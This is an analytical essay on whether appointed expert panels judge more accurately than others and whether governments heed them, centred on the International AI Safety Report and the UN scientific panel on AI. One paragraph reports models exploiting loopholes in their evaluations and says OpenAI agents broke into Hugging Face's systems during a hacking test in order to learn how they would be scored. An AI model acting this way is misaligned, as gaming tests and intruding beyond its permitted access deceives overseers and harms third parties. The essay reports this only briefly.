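In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested 123 people in the life sciences at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Participants ranged from newcomers to people with 50 years of experience. After brief introductions, they privately rated themselves and everyone else present from 0 to 10 on how well each person would answer questions about the workshop's subject. People's self-ratings correlated closely with their peers' ratings of them (0.68 to 0.94), even among strangers who had each spoken for about a minute.

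Participants then estimated five to ten quantities that the organisers could check, for example against unpublished experiments or regulators' databases. They saw one another's estimates, usually discussed them, and answered again in private. In the table, a positive correlation means that people with higher ratings were more accurate.

| Workshop subject | People | Questions | Correlation before discussion | Correlation after |
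|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 10 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 8 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of the twelve correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that status cannot identify the accurate people. That conclusion is a little strong, because most of the correlations are positive and a correlation in a workshop of 20 people must exceed about 0.44 to be significant. Pooling the six workshops, weighted by size, gives a correlation of about 0.19 in both rounds, just short of significance. Five to ten questions also give only a rough measure of a person's accuracy, which pushes the correlation towards zero. High standing is probably a weak sign of accuracy,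 and a correlation of 0.19 would explain less than 4% of the differences in accuracy between people.

Discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop, and the group's average afterward did about as well as the most highly rated person or better. A government might gain more from running a broad group well than from recruiting the most eminent person to join it.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* comes closer to testing whether appointed experts judge better. It had 76 participants make estimates about the Great Barrier Reef. The 55 who had previously been asked for expert advice on the reef were not clearly more accurate than the other 21. Academic title, employer and route of recruitment made no clear difference either, though people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better at judging their own uncertainty. Being asked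 for advice is less formal than being appointed, and a comparison with only 21 people would miss a small advantage.

### Fame and past scores

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers about 82,000 probability estimates, many about whether something would increase, decrease or stay the same. The experts were more accurate than undergraduates who had read short briefings, but less accurate than simple statistical rules that projected recent trends forward. They were hardly better in their own specialities than on subjects they followed in the news. The experts journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate, perhaps because journalists like a confident story.

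Tetlock's result should worry anyone who selects a panel for "globally recognised expertise", as the UN's envoy described its criterion, even though political commentators are not scientists and AI researchers get quicker feedback on at least some of their predictions.

Past scores worked much better. Tetlock and his colleagues later entered a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community funded from 2011. They called the top 2% of their volunteers each year "superforecasters", and these people kept most of their lead in the following years. This supports Goldman's view that track records may be a novice's best evidence, provided someone has kept them.

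### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, turned the same idea into a method for running panels, which he described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). The experts answer the client's questions along with perhaps ten "seed" questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon know. For each question, they give a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

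If she judges her own uncertainty well, 5% of the true values will fall below her range, 45% between its bottom and her median, 45% between her median and its top, and 5% above it. Call these expected shares p, and the shares she actually gets over N questions s. The gap between them is

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

For a well-calibrated expert, 2N × I roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Her calibration score is the probability that such an expert would get a gap at least this large by chance. Cooke multiplies it by an information score, which rises as her ranges get narrower, so that experts can't earn a high weight by giving uselessly wide ranges. The product is her weight, and anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff gets zero weight.

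Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. For the first, no true values fall below her ranges, five fall in the lower half, four in the upper half and one above. Her calibration score is 0.68. The second is overconfident. Three true values fall below his ranges, three in the lower half, two in the upper half and two above, so half fall outside his ranges. His score is 0.014. If their information scores were equal, she would get nearly 50 times his weight, whereas a simple average would weight them equally. In practice, his narrower ranges would raise his information score and slightly reduce the gap.

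Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke (2017) reviewed 33 studies that used Cooke's method, which weights experts by their performance on "seed" questions with known answers. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. However, Cooke was evaluating his own method, and the decision analyst Robert Clemen had found no significant advantage for performance weights in a similar check in 2008. With ten seed questions, an expert can still score well by luck. Testing experts seems worth trying when a panel estimates quantities, but it is of little use to a panel that mainly writes prose.

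No official AI panel appears to weight its members' judgements by their scores on seed questions, which are questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. Such questions would not be hard to find, because the UK AI Security Institute has test results it has not yet published, and its staff already work in the Safety Report's secretariat. Eminent people might refuse to be tested, though only one of the 124 people in Burgman's workshops withheld their answers.

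### Votes on drugs

Drug regulation is a closer parallel to a government panel on AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) appoints outside scientists to advisory committees, which vote in public on questions such as whether to approve a drug. Researchers can compare the votes with the members' declared financial ties.

Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006) read the transcripts of 221 FDA advisory committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 for *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*. At 73% of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict, but the FDA very rarely made anyone step aside. In the meetings they could analyse, people with any conflict were about 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. Removing them would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not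 have reversed any result.

Strangely, ties to a competitor predicted votes for the drug, but ties to the drug's own maker did not. Lurie and colleagues could study ties to the maker in only 11 meetings, too few to rule out an effect. They also suggest that panel members with ties to any company may view industry favourably in general.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) uses far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years, and distinguishes ties to a drug's sponsor from ties to its competitors. Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the drug, compared with members who had no ties. For members who served on advisory boards only for the sponsor, the odds were 4.97 times as high. If a member without ties had a 60% chance of voting for a drug, the chances for these two groups would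 be about 69% and 88%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no significant bias.

An AI developer's employee is tied to a single company, and a salary is a stronger tie than a seat on an advisory board. This favours the EU's ban on current employees over the UN's reliance on disclosure, at least for passages about the employer's own products. The analogy with panels that vote on whether a company may sell a product is loose, however, because the UN panel takes no such votes.

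Bias is also different from inaccuracy. *Experts and Financial Ties*, by Kyle and Camara, points out that industry ties may go with relevant expertise, so a member with such ties may vote for a drug because she knows more about it. Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, therefore compared votes with the FDA's final decisions and the stock market's reaction. Members with conflicts of interest were around 40% less likely than others to disagree with a decision to approve, and the paper concludes that excluding them might lower a committee's quality.

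Neither benchmark is very convincing. The FDA knows how its committee voted before it decides, and *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* finds that the agency follows its advisers in most cases. Agreement may show that members influenced the regulator or that they understood it. The stock market's reaction shows whether a vote surprised investors. Golec and Cooper's institute also had a Pfizer lawyer on its board of overseers, and their results depend on how a conflict is defined. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) finds a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, but a significant link in the opposite direction under a broader one. A better benchmark would be what later happened to patients who took the drugs.

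*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence that members' ties affect their votes. The evidence was consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings, among whom those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The FDA screens its members, whereas speakers choose to come, and Lurie and colleagues counted 47 occasions on which a drug's sponsor had flown a speaker in. This is some evidence that appointment can filter out partisans, even if it doesn't find the best judges. By the same logic, a legislature that lets interested parties volunteer as witnesses should discount their testimony more than a screened panel's advice.

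Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, estimate that deliberation makes FDA committees significantly more accurate. They infer accuracy from a statistical model of how members learn from one another, so the result depends on that model, but Burgman's workshops also showed gains from discussion.

### Which way panels err

The earlier formula for the value of a panel of 40 assumed that members' errors average out to zero over many questions. If a profession leans in one direction, adding members doesn't remove the lean, so readers have to correct for it.

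Climate projections have existed long enough to be checked against later measurements. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, gathered studies that did this for the IPCC. In 2001 the panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice shrank much faster than the models had indicated. Temperatures rose within the upper part of the projected range. The panel's first assessment, however, projected more warming than occurred. On hurricanes, the panel's claims were slightly firmer than those of a later group of specialists.

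Brysse and colleagues call climate scientists' tendency to underestimate change "erring on the side of least drama". They think scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Fear of attack by sceptics may also make scientists more cautious. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they had only a few projections to examine, and that natural variation in the climate may explain some of the errors. The comparisons of projections with observations also share much of their data, so several studies finding the same error are weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be.

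A panel on AI may not lean the same way. Critics publicly accused climate scientists of alarmism, whereas several of the most prominent people in AI have themselves warned of extinction. A panel could also understate how fast AI systems improve while overstating how dangerous they are, since these are separate judgements.

### How AI experts' forecasts have done

The clearest scored record of expert forecasts on AI comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It included 80 specialists in AI, biological, nuclear and climate risks, and 89 superforecasters. Researchers rather than a government chose the specialists, though many would be plausible candidates for a panel. In September 2025 the institute published the scores for questions with known answers.

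Across all subjects, the specialists and superforecasters did not differ significantly in accuracy. Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The institute found that, on four tests of AI ability, the specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups were furthest off on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 and the superforecasters 2.3%, but systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI performed at gold-medal level by July 2025.

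The specialists were less surprised, so knowledge of the field seems to have helped. But a single general advance in AI models raised the results on all four tests, so they are not four separate pieces of evidence. Someone who knew nothing about AI but extended the recent trend might have beaten both groups, as the simple rules did in Tetlock's study.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts. In a 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, it judged that recent test results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress, even after several years in which to correct the error. A minister who reads an expert panel's forecast of AI capabilities should probably expect them sooner than the panel does. She can't adjust forecasts of harm in the same way, because nobody can yet check the accuracy of a probability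 of catastrophe.

### What became of the Safety Report's statements

A panel's statement can be wrong on the evidence available when the panel made it, or it can be right at the time and later go out of date. The first reflects badly on the panel's judgement. The second mostly results from how quickly AI changes, though a panel can still be at fault for not warning readers that a figure will soon be out of date.

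In February 2026, the Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues said that developers could rely on AI agents for some programming jobs that take a person half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year before. By April, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The survey's figure, three times the Safety Report's, is the fairer comparison. METR's is 32 times as high, but it required success in only half of the attempts, which is much easier than reliable success.

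The statement seems to have been right when the text was finished, but it was out of date within about three months. The previous year's figure appeared beside it, so a careful reader could see that the figure was rising quickly. A minister who remembered only "half an hour" would soon have been badly misinformed. The text could have included an estimate of how long the figure was likely to hold.

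The 2025 edition went out of date even faster. Its writers finished in early December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced much better results in programming and scientific reasoning from its o3 model. Bengio added a note about the results before publication in January.

In late 2025, he and his team introduced Key Updates, short reports between the annual editions, to shorten this delay. The first, in October, covered AI's capabilities and the resulting risks, and the second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management. The *Second Key Update* lists 13 writers, compared with 33 for the 2026 edition. The Expert Advisory Panel still gave technical feedback, and senior advisers still appear among the contributors, but the update thanks only three other people for comments and names no companies or civil-society organisations as reviewers. The team therefore seems to have gained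 speed partly by using fewer outside reviewers, which is reasonable for reporting new measurements but riskier for contested judgements.

Some of the update's claims can already be checked, including its count of at least 12 companies with published safety frameworks, which are documents setting out how they will test and control more capable models. The count was right, as METR's own list at the time also had 12. It soon became less informative, because it would still include Anthropic after the company rewrote its framework in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

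The update also put open-weight models, which anyone can download, less than a year behind the best closed ones. This is harder to settle. In September 2026 Xiaomi said its open model had scored 46.3 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where the leading closed model had 58. Converting that gap into months would require knowing when a closed model first reached about 46 on the same version of the index.

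Bengio and colleagues warned in the 2026 edition that models were increasingly exploiting loopholes in the tests developers use to evaluate them, and this warning has held up well. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the test would be scored.

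The edition's outlook to 2030 can't be proved wrong in the same way, because it allows for progress to slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. That may be an honest description of the uncertainty, but it can't add to the writers' track record. Bengio says the team drew on the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD for more specific forecasts and scenarios, which will be worth scoring against what happens.

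The 2024 interim edition forecast that by the end of 2026, if trends continued, developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times as much computation as the largest of 2023. Companies now seldom disclose these figures, so it may not be clear by then whether the forecast was right.

None of these statements was clearly wrong at the time. But most describe the present, which is easier than forecasting, and a handful of examples can't show how accurate the three editions are overall. Specialists could check 100 claims drawn at random from them and mark each as right, wrong, outdated or uncheckable.

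### The missing test

Even a perfect audit would show only that the panel's writers did well, and other people with similar knowledge might have done just as well. No published study appears to compare the people appointed to an AI panel with equally qualified people who were not.

The UN's roughly 2,560 unsuccessful applicants would make a good comparison group, because they all wanted the job and submitted the same form and a short CV. Under a confidentiality agreement with the UN, a researcher could match each of the 40 members with four applicants of similar field, seniority and publication record. The best matches would be people who met the merit standard and missed a seat only because the panel needed a balance of regions or disciplines.

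All 200 would then privately answer the same 50 questions. Half could ask for probabilities of events that will be settled within a year, such as whether a model will pass a given test or whether a law will take effect on time. The other half should concern existing evidence, because synthesising research is the panel's main task. For example, a question could describe two experiments and ask which of them another team had failed to reproduce. The researcher would score each probability by its squared distance from the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and compare the groups' averages.

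Such a test could miss a modest advantage. With 40 members and 160 applicants, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. At that size, the average member would outscore about 69% of the comparison group. Adding applicants would hardly help, because there are only 40 members. Even if all 2,560 took part, the detectable difference would fall only to 0.45 standard deviations. Including the EU panel's 60 members, each with four matches, would lower it to about 0.3.

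The current members have also spent months reading drafts and talking to one another, so a better score might reflect what they learned on the panel rather than the ability they had when the UN chose them. Their terms end in February 2029, and the next open call could avoid this problem by putting 20 forecasting questions on the application form. Reviewers would not see the answers, and researchers would open them once the outcomes were known. All applicants would answer before anyone joined the panel, and nobody could decline after learning they had been rejected.

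If members scored no higher than applicants with similar CVs, the result would support the argument that people who can judge public credentials learn nothing more from an appointment, but it would not show that the members were poor judges. If members scored higher, the reviewers must have found something not in the CVs, and the UN would have reason to keep its method. Adding a group of superforecasters would show whether either set of specialists is more accurate than people chosen purely for past accuracy.

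The UN would be taking a risk, since critics could easily quote an unflattering result against the panel. It could reduce that risk by publishing only group averages and committing in advance to release them whatever the results.

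## Whether governments and the public accept the panels' word

Governments have already decided how to treat the panels' reports without a test like this. Lawmakers in California and China appear to have borrowed from the International AI Safety Report, while the US government has turned away from both international assessments. Nobody has measured the panels' accuracy well enough to justify either response, so governments must be judging the reports on other grounds.

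### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Researchers on environmental policy have long asked why officials use some scientific assessments and ignore others. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, argue that an assessment affects decisions only if its users think it has enough of three qualities:

- Salience: it answers a question the users actually face, in time for their decision.
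- Credibility: it meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy.
- Legitimacy: the process behind it was fair and took account of different people's values, interests and circumstances.

They build up to this with hypothetical cases. If one scientist advises one official, the main difficulty is salience, because the scientist may not know what the official needs. If a second scientist contradicts the first, the official has to decide whom to believe. If several officials with different interests rely on the same advice, each will also ask whether the process treated them fairly. A panel that advises 193 governments faces all of these difficulties at once.

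Each quality is a matter of perception, so users can disagree about it, and an assessment could do well on all three and still be wrong. People who cannot assess the science judge credibility by proxies, such as which experts took part, which organisations ran the process and whether the experts were officially appointed. "Legitimacy" here is narrower than political legitimacy, since a government may think a process fair and still deny that the body has the right to advise it.

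Cash and colleagues found that an assessment seriously lacking one quality can fail even if it is strong in the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed for lack of salience, because the governments it was meant for had little interest in the questions its scientists asked. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries questioned its legitimacy because so few of its scientists came from those countries.

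Cash and his co-authors examined water management in the United States, El Niño forecasts in the Pacific and southern Africa, and North Atlantic fisheries, among other subjects. The better-known version of their argument, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*. The theory's weakness is that someone who already knows officials ignored an assessment can usually find a quality it lacked. The theory includes thresholds without specifying where they lie, so it explains past failures better than it predicts new ones.

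Its most useful claim for AI panels is that efforts to raise one quality often lower another, although sometimes they raise both.

| Choice | Likely gain | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Governments help set the questions, as at the IPCC | Salience | Credibility, if users suspect that politics shaped the answers |
| Scientists write without officials, as for the Safety Report | Credibility | Salience, if the scientists miss what officials need |
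| Organisers leave out sceptics and unconventional experts | Credibility among mainstream scientists | Legitimacy |
| Selectors balance regions, as for the UN Scientific Panel | Legitimacy | Credibility among people who see the balance as political |

Choosing members by region affects a panel's credibility differently with different audiences. An official in Nairobi may find a panel more credible because it includes Africans, while a computer scientist in California may suspect that those seats went to weaker candidates. Including Africans could also make the panel more accurate, since members from different regions may be less likely to make the same errors.

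### Balancing science and politics at the UN

Tony Oweke applies a similar idea to the UN panel in his June 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. He balances only scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and counts attention to governments' priorities as part of legitimacy. Cash and colleagues would call much of that salience. Separating salience from legitimacy helps here, because a government could be satisfied with the panel's procedure but have no use for its findings.

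Oweke compares the panel with the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, where governments also help to define the questions. He adds that the IPCC's approval sessions, which the AI panel does not have, have become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The AI panel can publish thematic briefs between its annual reports, with less scientific scrutiny. The briefs will probably make the panel more useful to ministers and a little less reliable.

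Governments disagreed about their own influence over the panel, but Oweke reports wide agreement that it should be independent of the large technology companies. Industry pays for much AI research, which he argues favours commercial applications over work on AI's effects on society. A panel that surveys published research reflects that imbalance even if no company contacts its members.

He thinks the panel can earn political legitimacy by being open about how it sets its procedures, showing that it does so independently, and representing diverse views in its reports. Its credibility will depend on rigorous methods for selecting evidence and reviewing drafts. The panel has to devise all this itself, although most of its members don't know the UN's politics. Writing about the July report, Tucker and colleagues similarly argue that climate scientists had to earn trust through transparency and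 that the AI panel cannot assume it will be trusted.

Olugbade and McCarthy argue that an international scientific panel on AI is inherently political, because it is partly a scientific body and partly a diplomatic one. This seems right about the choice of members and subjects, but less so about particular findings, since whether a model completed a cyberattack does not depend on who appointed the people reporting it.

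### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of the panel's Russian member. According to the United Nations, the Assembly might have appointed the panel without a vote if the United States had not asked for a recorded one. At the same meeting, the Assembly filled two posts in a UN oversight unit without a vote, one of them with an American.

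The American delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and invoked sovereignty. She called the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the forum for governments that the same resolution created, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

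The panel assesses research and has no power to regulate. United Nations University (2025) argues that keeping assessment separate from regulation preserves scientific credibility. But the panel's reports inform the Dialogue, where governments discuss what to do about AI, so the American worry that assessment would lead to rules had some basis. The objection was to the UN's role rather than the scientists' competence, so appointing better scientists would not have answered it.

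Supporters wanted different things from the panel. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, recalled the bloc's demand for the "fair inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance and regretted that there had been a vote. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building, or helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure, as a core issue. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and 15 other countries, emphasised scientific excellence and independence. The British delegate said that governments would use the reports widely only if they trusted the panel's independence, rigour, integrity and ability to reflect diverse perspectives. In Cash's terms, the developing countries were asking for legitimacy and salience, and the Europeans mainly for credibility.

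Of the UN's 193 member states, 72 cast no vote. If the EU's 27 members and the 14 countries other than Ukraine that joined its statement all voted in favour, at most 76 of the votes in favour came from other countries. More than 50 of the Group of 77's 134 members must then have cast no vote, although their bloc supported the panel. Some delegations were probably just absent. The vote of 117 to 2 shows that few governments wanted to oppose the panel in public, but the 117 that voted for it may not act on its findings.

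US opposition matters more than the country's single vote suggests. The panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Most of the companies that the reports describe are subject to American law.

### How American support for the Safety Report ended

The US government backed the first full edition of the Safety Report, which came out in late January 2025 and listed the Commerce Department among its supporters. Two weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

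This change of emphasis did not immediately end American participation. In July 2025 the UK government still listed Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department, as the US nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel. Under its notice, nominees are to comment on drafts and to share and promote the findings in their own countries. By February 2026 the United States was no longer on the list of nominating countries in the second edition by Bengio and colleagues. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but had declined to put their government's name to the final version. The Commerce Department did not explain why.

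The US administration may have disliked the report's content, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general, having left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. Two facts point towards a general withdrawal. Under the 2024 rules, a nominee who disagreed with a passage could have the disagreement noted in the report, so an official who objected to a few findings could have said so and stayed. Later the same month, the United States also voted against the UN panel before its members had written anything. Neither fact rules out an objection to the report as a whole, or to emphasising safety at all.

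The withdrawal should barely change how much readers trust the report. Its 33 writers did not speak for governments, and nine of them work at American universities. Washington's endorsement would have been slight evidence for the findings if American officials had checked them and found them sound, but Bengio and colleagues state that the advisory panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy. The withdrawal matters more in practice, because the United States no longer has an official whose job includes promoting the findings there.

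### What lawmakers have taken from the reports

A government that cites a report may have changed its policy because of it, or may be using it to lend authority to something it already intended to do. The report influenced the policy only if the policy would have been different without it. Nobody can observe that directly, but there is indirect evidence, such as the order of events and whether lawmakers borrowed something distinctive from the report.

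The best leads come from a July 2026 discussion among officials and researchers from several countries, summarised for the Brookings Institution in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Participants said that the incident-reporting provisions in California's SB 53 cover four categories of risk and draw on the state working group's report and the Safety Report. The Safety Report probably supplied some of the law's vocabulary, while the political decision to regulate had other causes, since the working group grew out of the governor's veto of an earlier bill.

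Participants also noted that the Safety Report's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks appears in Chinese law on AI and guides later work on tracking those risks. Because AI risks can be classified in many ways, a matching classification is better evidence of borrowing than a law that mentions cyberattacks, which every government worries about. Chinese officials may still use the categories without accepting the report's view of how serious each risk is. Participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously without evidence of human-level AI.

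These accounts are second-hand and anonymous, since the discussion's rules barred attributing remarks. Someone could check them by comparing successive drafts of each law with the Safety Report's text and asking the drafters what they had read.

International summits have taken up less. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, complained in the Taipei Times (2025) that the Paris summit should at least have addressed the security concerns in the Safety Report, which had come out the month before. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. A refusal to sign doesn't always mean that a government rejects the science. Britain had commissioned the Safety Report, and its spokesperson said that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance".

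Bengio did not expect the next summit, in India in February 2026, to produce treaties, but he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that international coordination can also be informal. At the summit he discussed the report with Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute, in a session recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). British and Indian ministers had also written forewords to the report. Conversations like this may matter a great deal, but outsiders can trace little of their effect, and writing a foreword does not commit a minister to any action.

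The G7 countries, by contrast, scaled back their safety concerns in favour of messages about prosperity, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The Safety Report's evidence for several risks grew over the same period, which suggests that it did not strongly influence these governments. They might have scaled back further without the report, but nobody can say by how much.

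### Geneva, July 2026

Bengio and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, presented the UN panel's preliminary report at the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July. This was the panel's first chance to put a report before all the member states. They deliberately made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the panel's role of providing evidence. The Safety Report follows the same policy. Leaving out recommendations protects credibility, but ministries in small countries, which have the fewest people for the task, must work out for themselves what the findings imply.

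The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A report whose executive summary emphasises losing control of AI could therefore seem to many governments to address other groups' priorities instead of their own. The panel addressed their concern elsewhere, writing that the divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops as well as from unequal access to it.

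The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. That summer the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. The delay may have been sensible, but it shows that a government can praise independent evidence and still base its policy on other considerations.

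Tanner and colleagues do not report any government changing a policy because of the panel's findings, but this means little so far because their article appeared only about six weeks after the panel's report. Some participants in their discussion valued the report for moving the UN's conversation beyond capacity-building into safety and security, while others found the talks abstract.

Child safety is one area where the panel's effect is easy to overstate. The panel had devoted part of a chapter to the subject, and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge at Geneva. But the G7's leaders had already promised in June, before the report came out, that AI systems would suit the age of their users. The panel may have added evidence to a cause that already had support.

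Governments were also backing other projects. In late June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI, and in July 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate yet for later sessions.

### Whether official backing persuades the public

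No published experiment seems to have tested whether people are more likely to believe a claim about AI when they learn that the UN or a government appointed the experts making it. Research on climate change and medicine comes closest, but it mostly tests the effects of scientists' agreement or political associations rather than their official status.

The broadest experiment is Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues' *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), with 10,527 participants. Some of them read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message raised their estimates of how many scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations, so the average reader's estimate was higher than those of about 68% of the people who had not seen it. Its effect on people's own beliefs about climate change was only 0.06 to 0.10 standard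 deviations, and it did not directly increase support for public action.

People apparently learn what experts think much more easily than they adopt the experts' view. The climate message was also unusually strong, because 97% agreement is close to unanimity. An AI panel that honestly reported its members' disagreements would have a weaker message, and a single announcement from it would probably have little effect on public opinion.

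Association with politicians can reduce trust in scientific experts. In an experiment with about 4,000 Americans, reported in Floyd Zhang's *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), some participants learned that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less and were less likely to ask for its articles on vaccines. Biden supporters' trust barely rose. Accepting a government appointment is much less partisan than endorsing a candidate, but the result suggests that official backing may lose a panel more trust among the government's opponents than it gains among its supporters.

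A simple experiment that has not been run could test whether a text's stated source changes how much people believe it. Researchers could show everyone the same paragraph on AI-assisted cyberattacks and vary only the description of who wrote it: independent scientists, scientists appointed by the UN, or scientists whose text governments had approved. They would need about 1,570 people per description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two descriptions. They should also ask beforehand whether participants trust the UN. If the UN label raised belief by 0.2 standard deviations among half of the readers and lowered it by the same amount among the other half, the average would show no effect.

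### A council of governments beside the scientists

In April 2025, while states were still negotiating over the UN panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). The paper proposed two bodies with separate tasks, to combine scientific independence with governments' support.

| | Expert Committee | Advisory Council |
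|---|---|---|
| Members | 15 to 20 experts | 40 states |
| How they get their seats | Open nominations, a list from the Secretary-General and approval by the Council | Election by the General Assembly for three years |
| Who could not or should not be left out | Excludes people with current ties to industry or government | Would include the leading AI countries by custom |
| Power over the annual report | Drafts it by consensus | Approves or amends it by a two-thirds vote |

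The experts' draft would stand unless two-thirds of the Council voted to change it, though any state could add a dissenting footnote. Working groups of 15 to 20 outside specialists, with at most three people from industry in each, would supply the detail and represent every credible position in their reports.

Morse and colleagues argue that governments will publicise and use a report they have approved. They prefer a two-thirds vote to the IPCC's consensus rule because waiting for every government to agree would take too long for an annual report. They also cite precedents in which elected governments oversee technical work, such as the 35-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

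A two-thirds majority of the Council's 40 members is 27 states. If the Council's seats matched the composition of the General Assembly, members of the Group of 77 would hold about 28 of them and could rewrite the report without anyone else's support. Reserved seats for each region and for the leading AI countries might reduce that number, and the Group doesn't always vote together, as Paraguay and Tunisia showed in February 2026. Any 14 states could also block approval of the whole report.

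The power to amend is the proposal's weakest part. At the IPCC, authors check governments' changes to the summary against the full report. Under this plan, a two-thirds vote of governments could overrule the Expert Committee on the text. Readers could then no longer tell whether a sentence reflected the evidence or the view of a majority of governments. Cash and colleagues expect science to lose credibility when it appears politically biased. It may be true that 27 governments will seldom agree to distort a finding on an obscure technical point, but governments care most about the findings that reflect badly on them.

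The footnotes have the advantages of government involvement without this drawback. A dissenting state would have to say publicly which finding it rejected, and the scientists' sentence would remain for comparison. The UN panel sets its own working methods, so it could, without a new Assembly resolution, invite governments to comment on a draft and publish their comments with its replies.

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment suggested another way to divide the work, with one independent report and one UN report. The UN could draw on the independent report's technical depth and give it more political influence, but linking the two too closely could slow or compromise the independent one. Governments ended up with roughly this arrangement. It has kept China involved in both assessments, since a Chinese nominee advises on the Safety Report and two Chinese scientists sit on the UN panel. The United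 States declined to support either. It disputes the UN's authority over AI, but the Safety Report came from a close ally and gave governments no power over the text.
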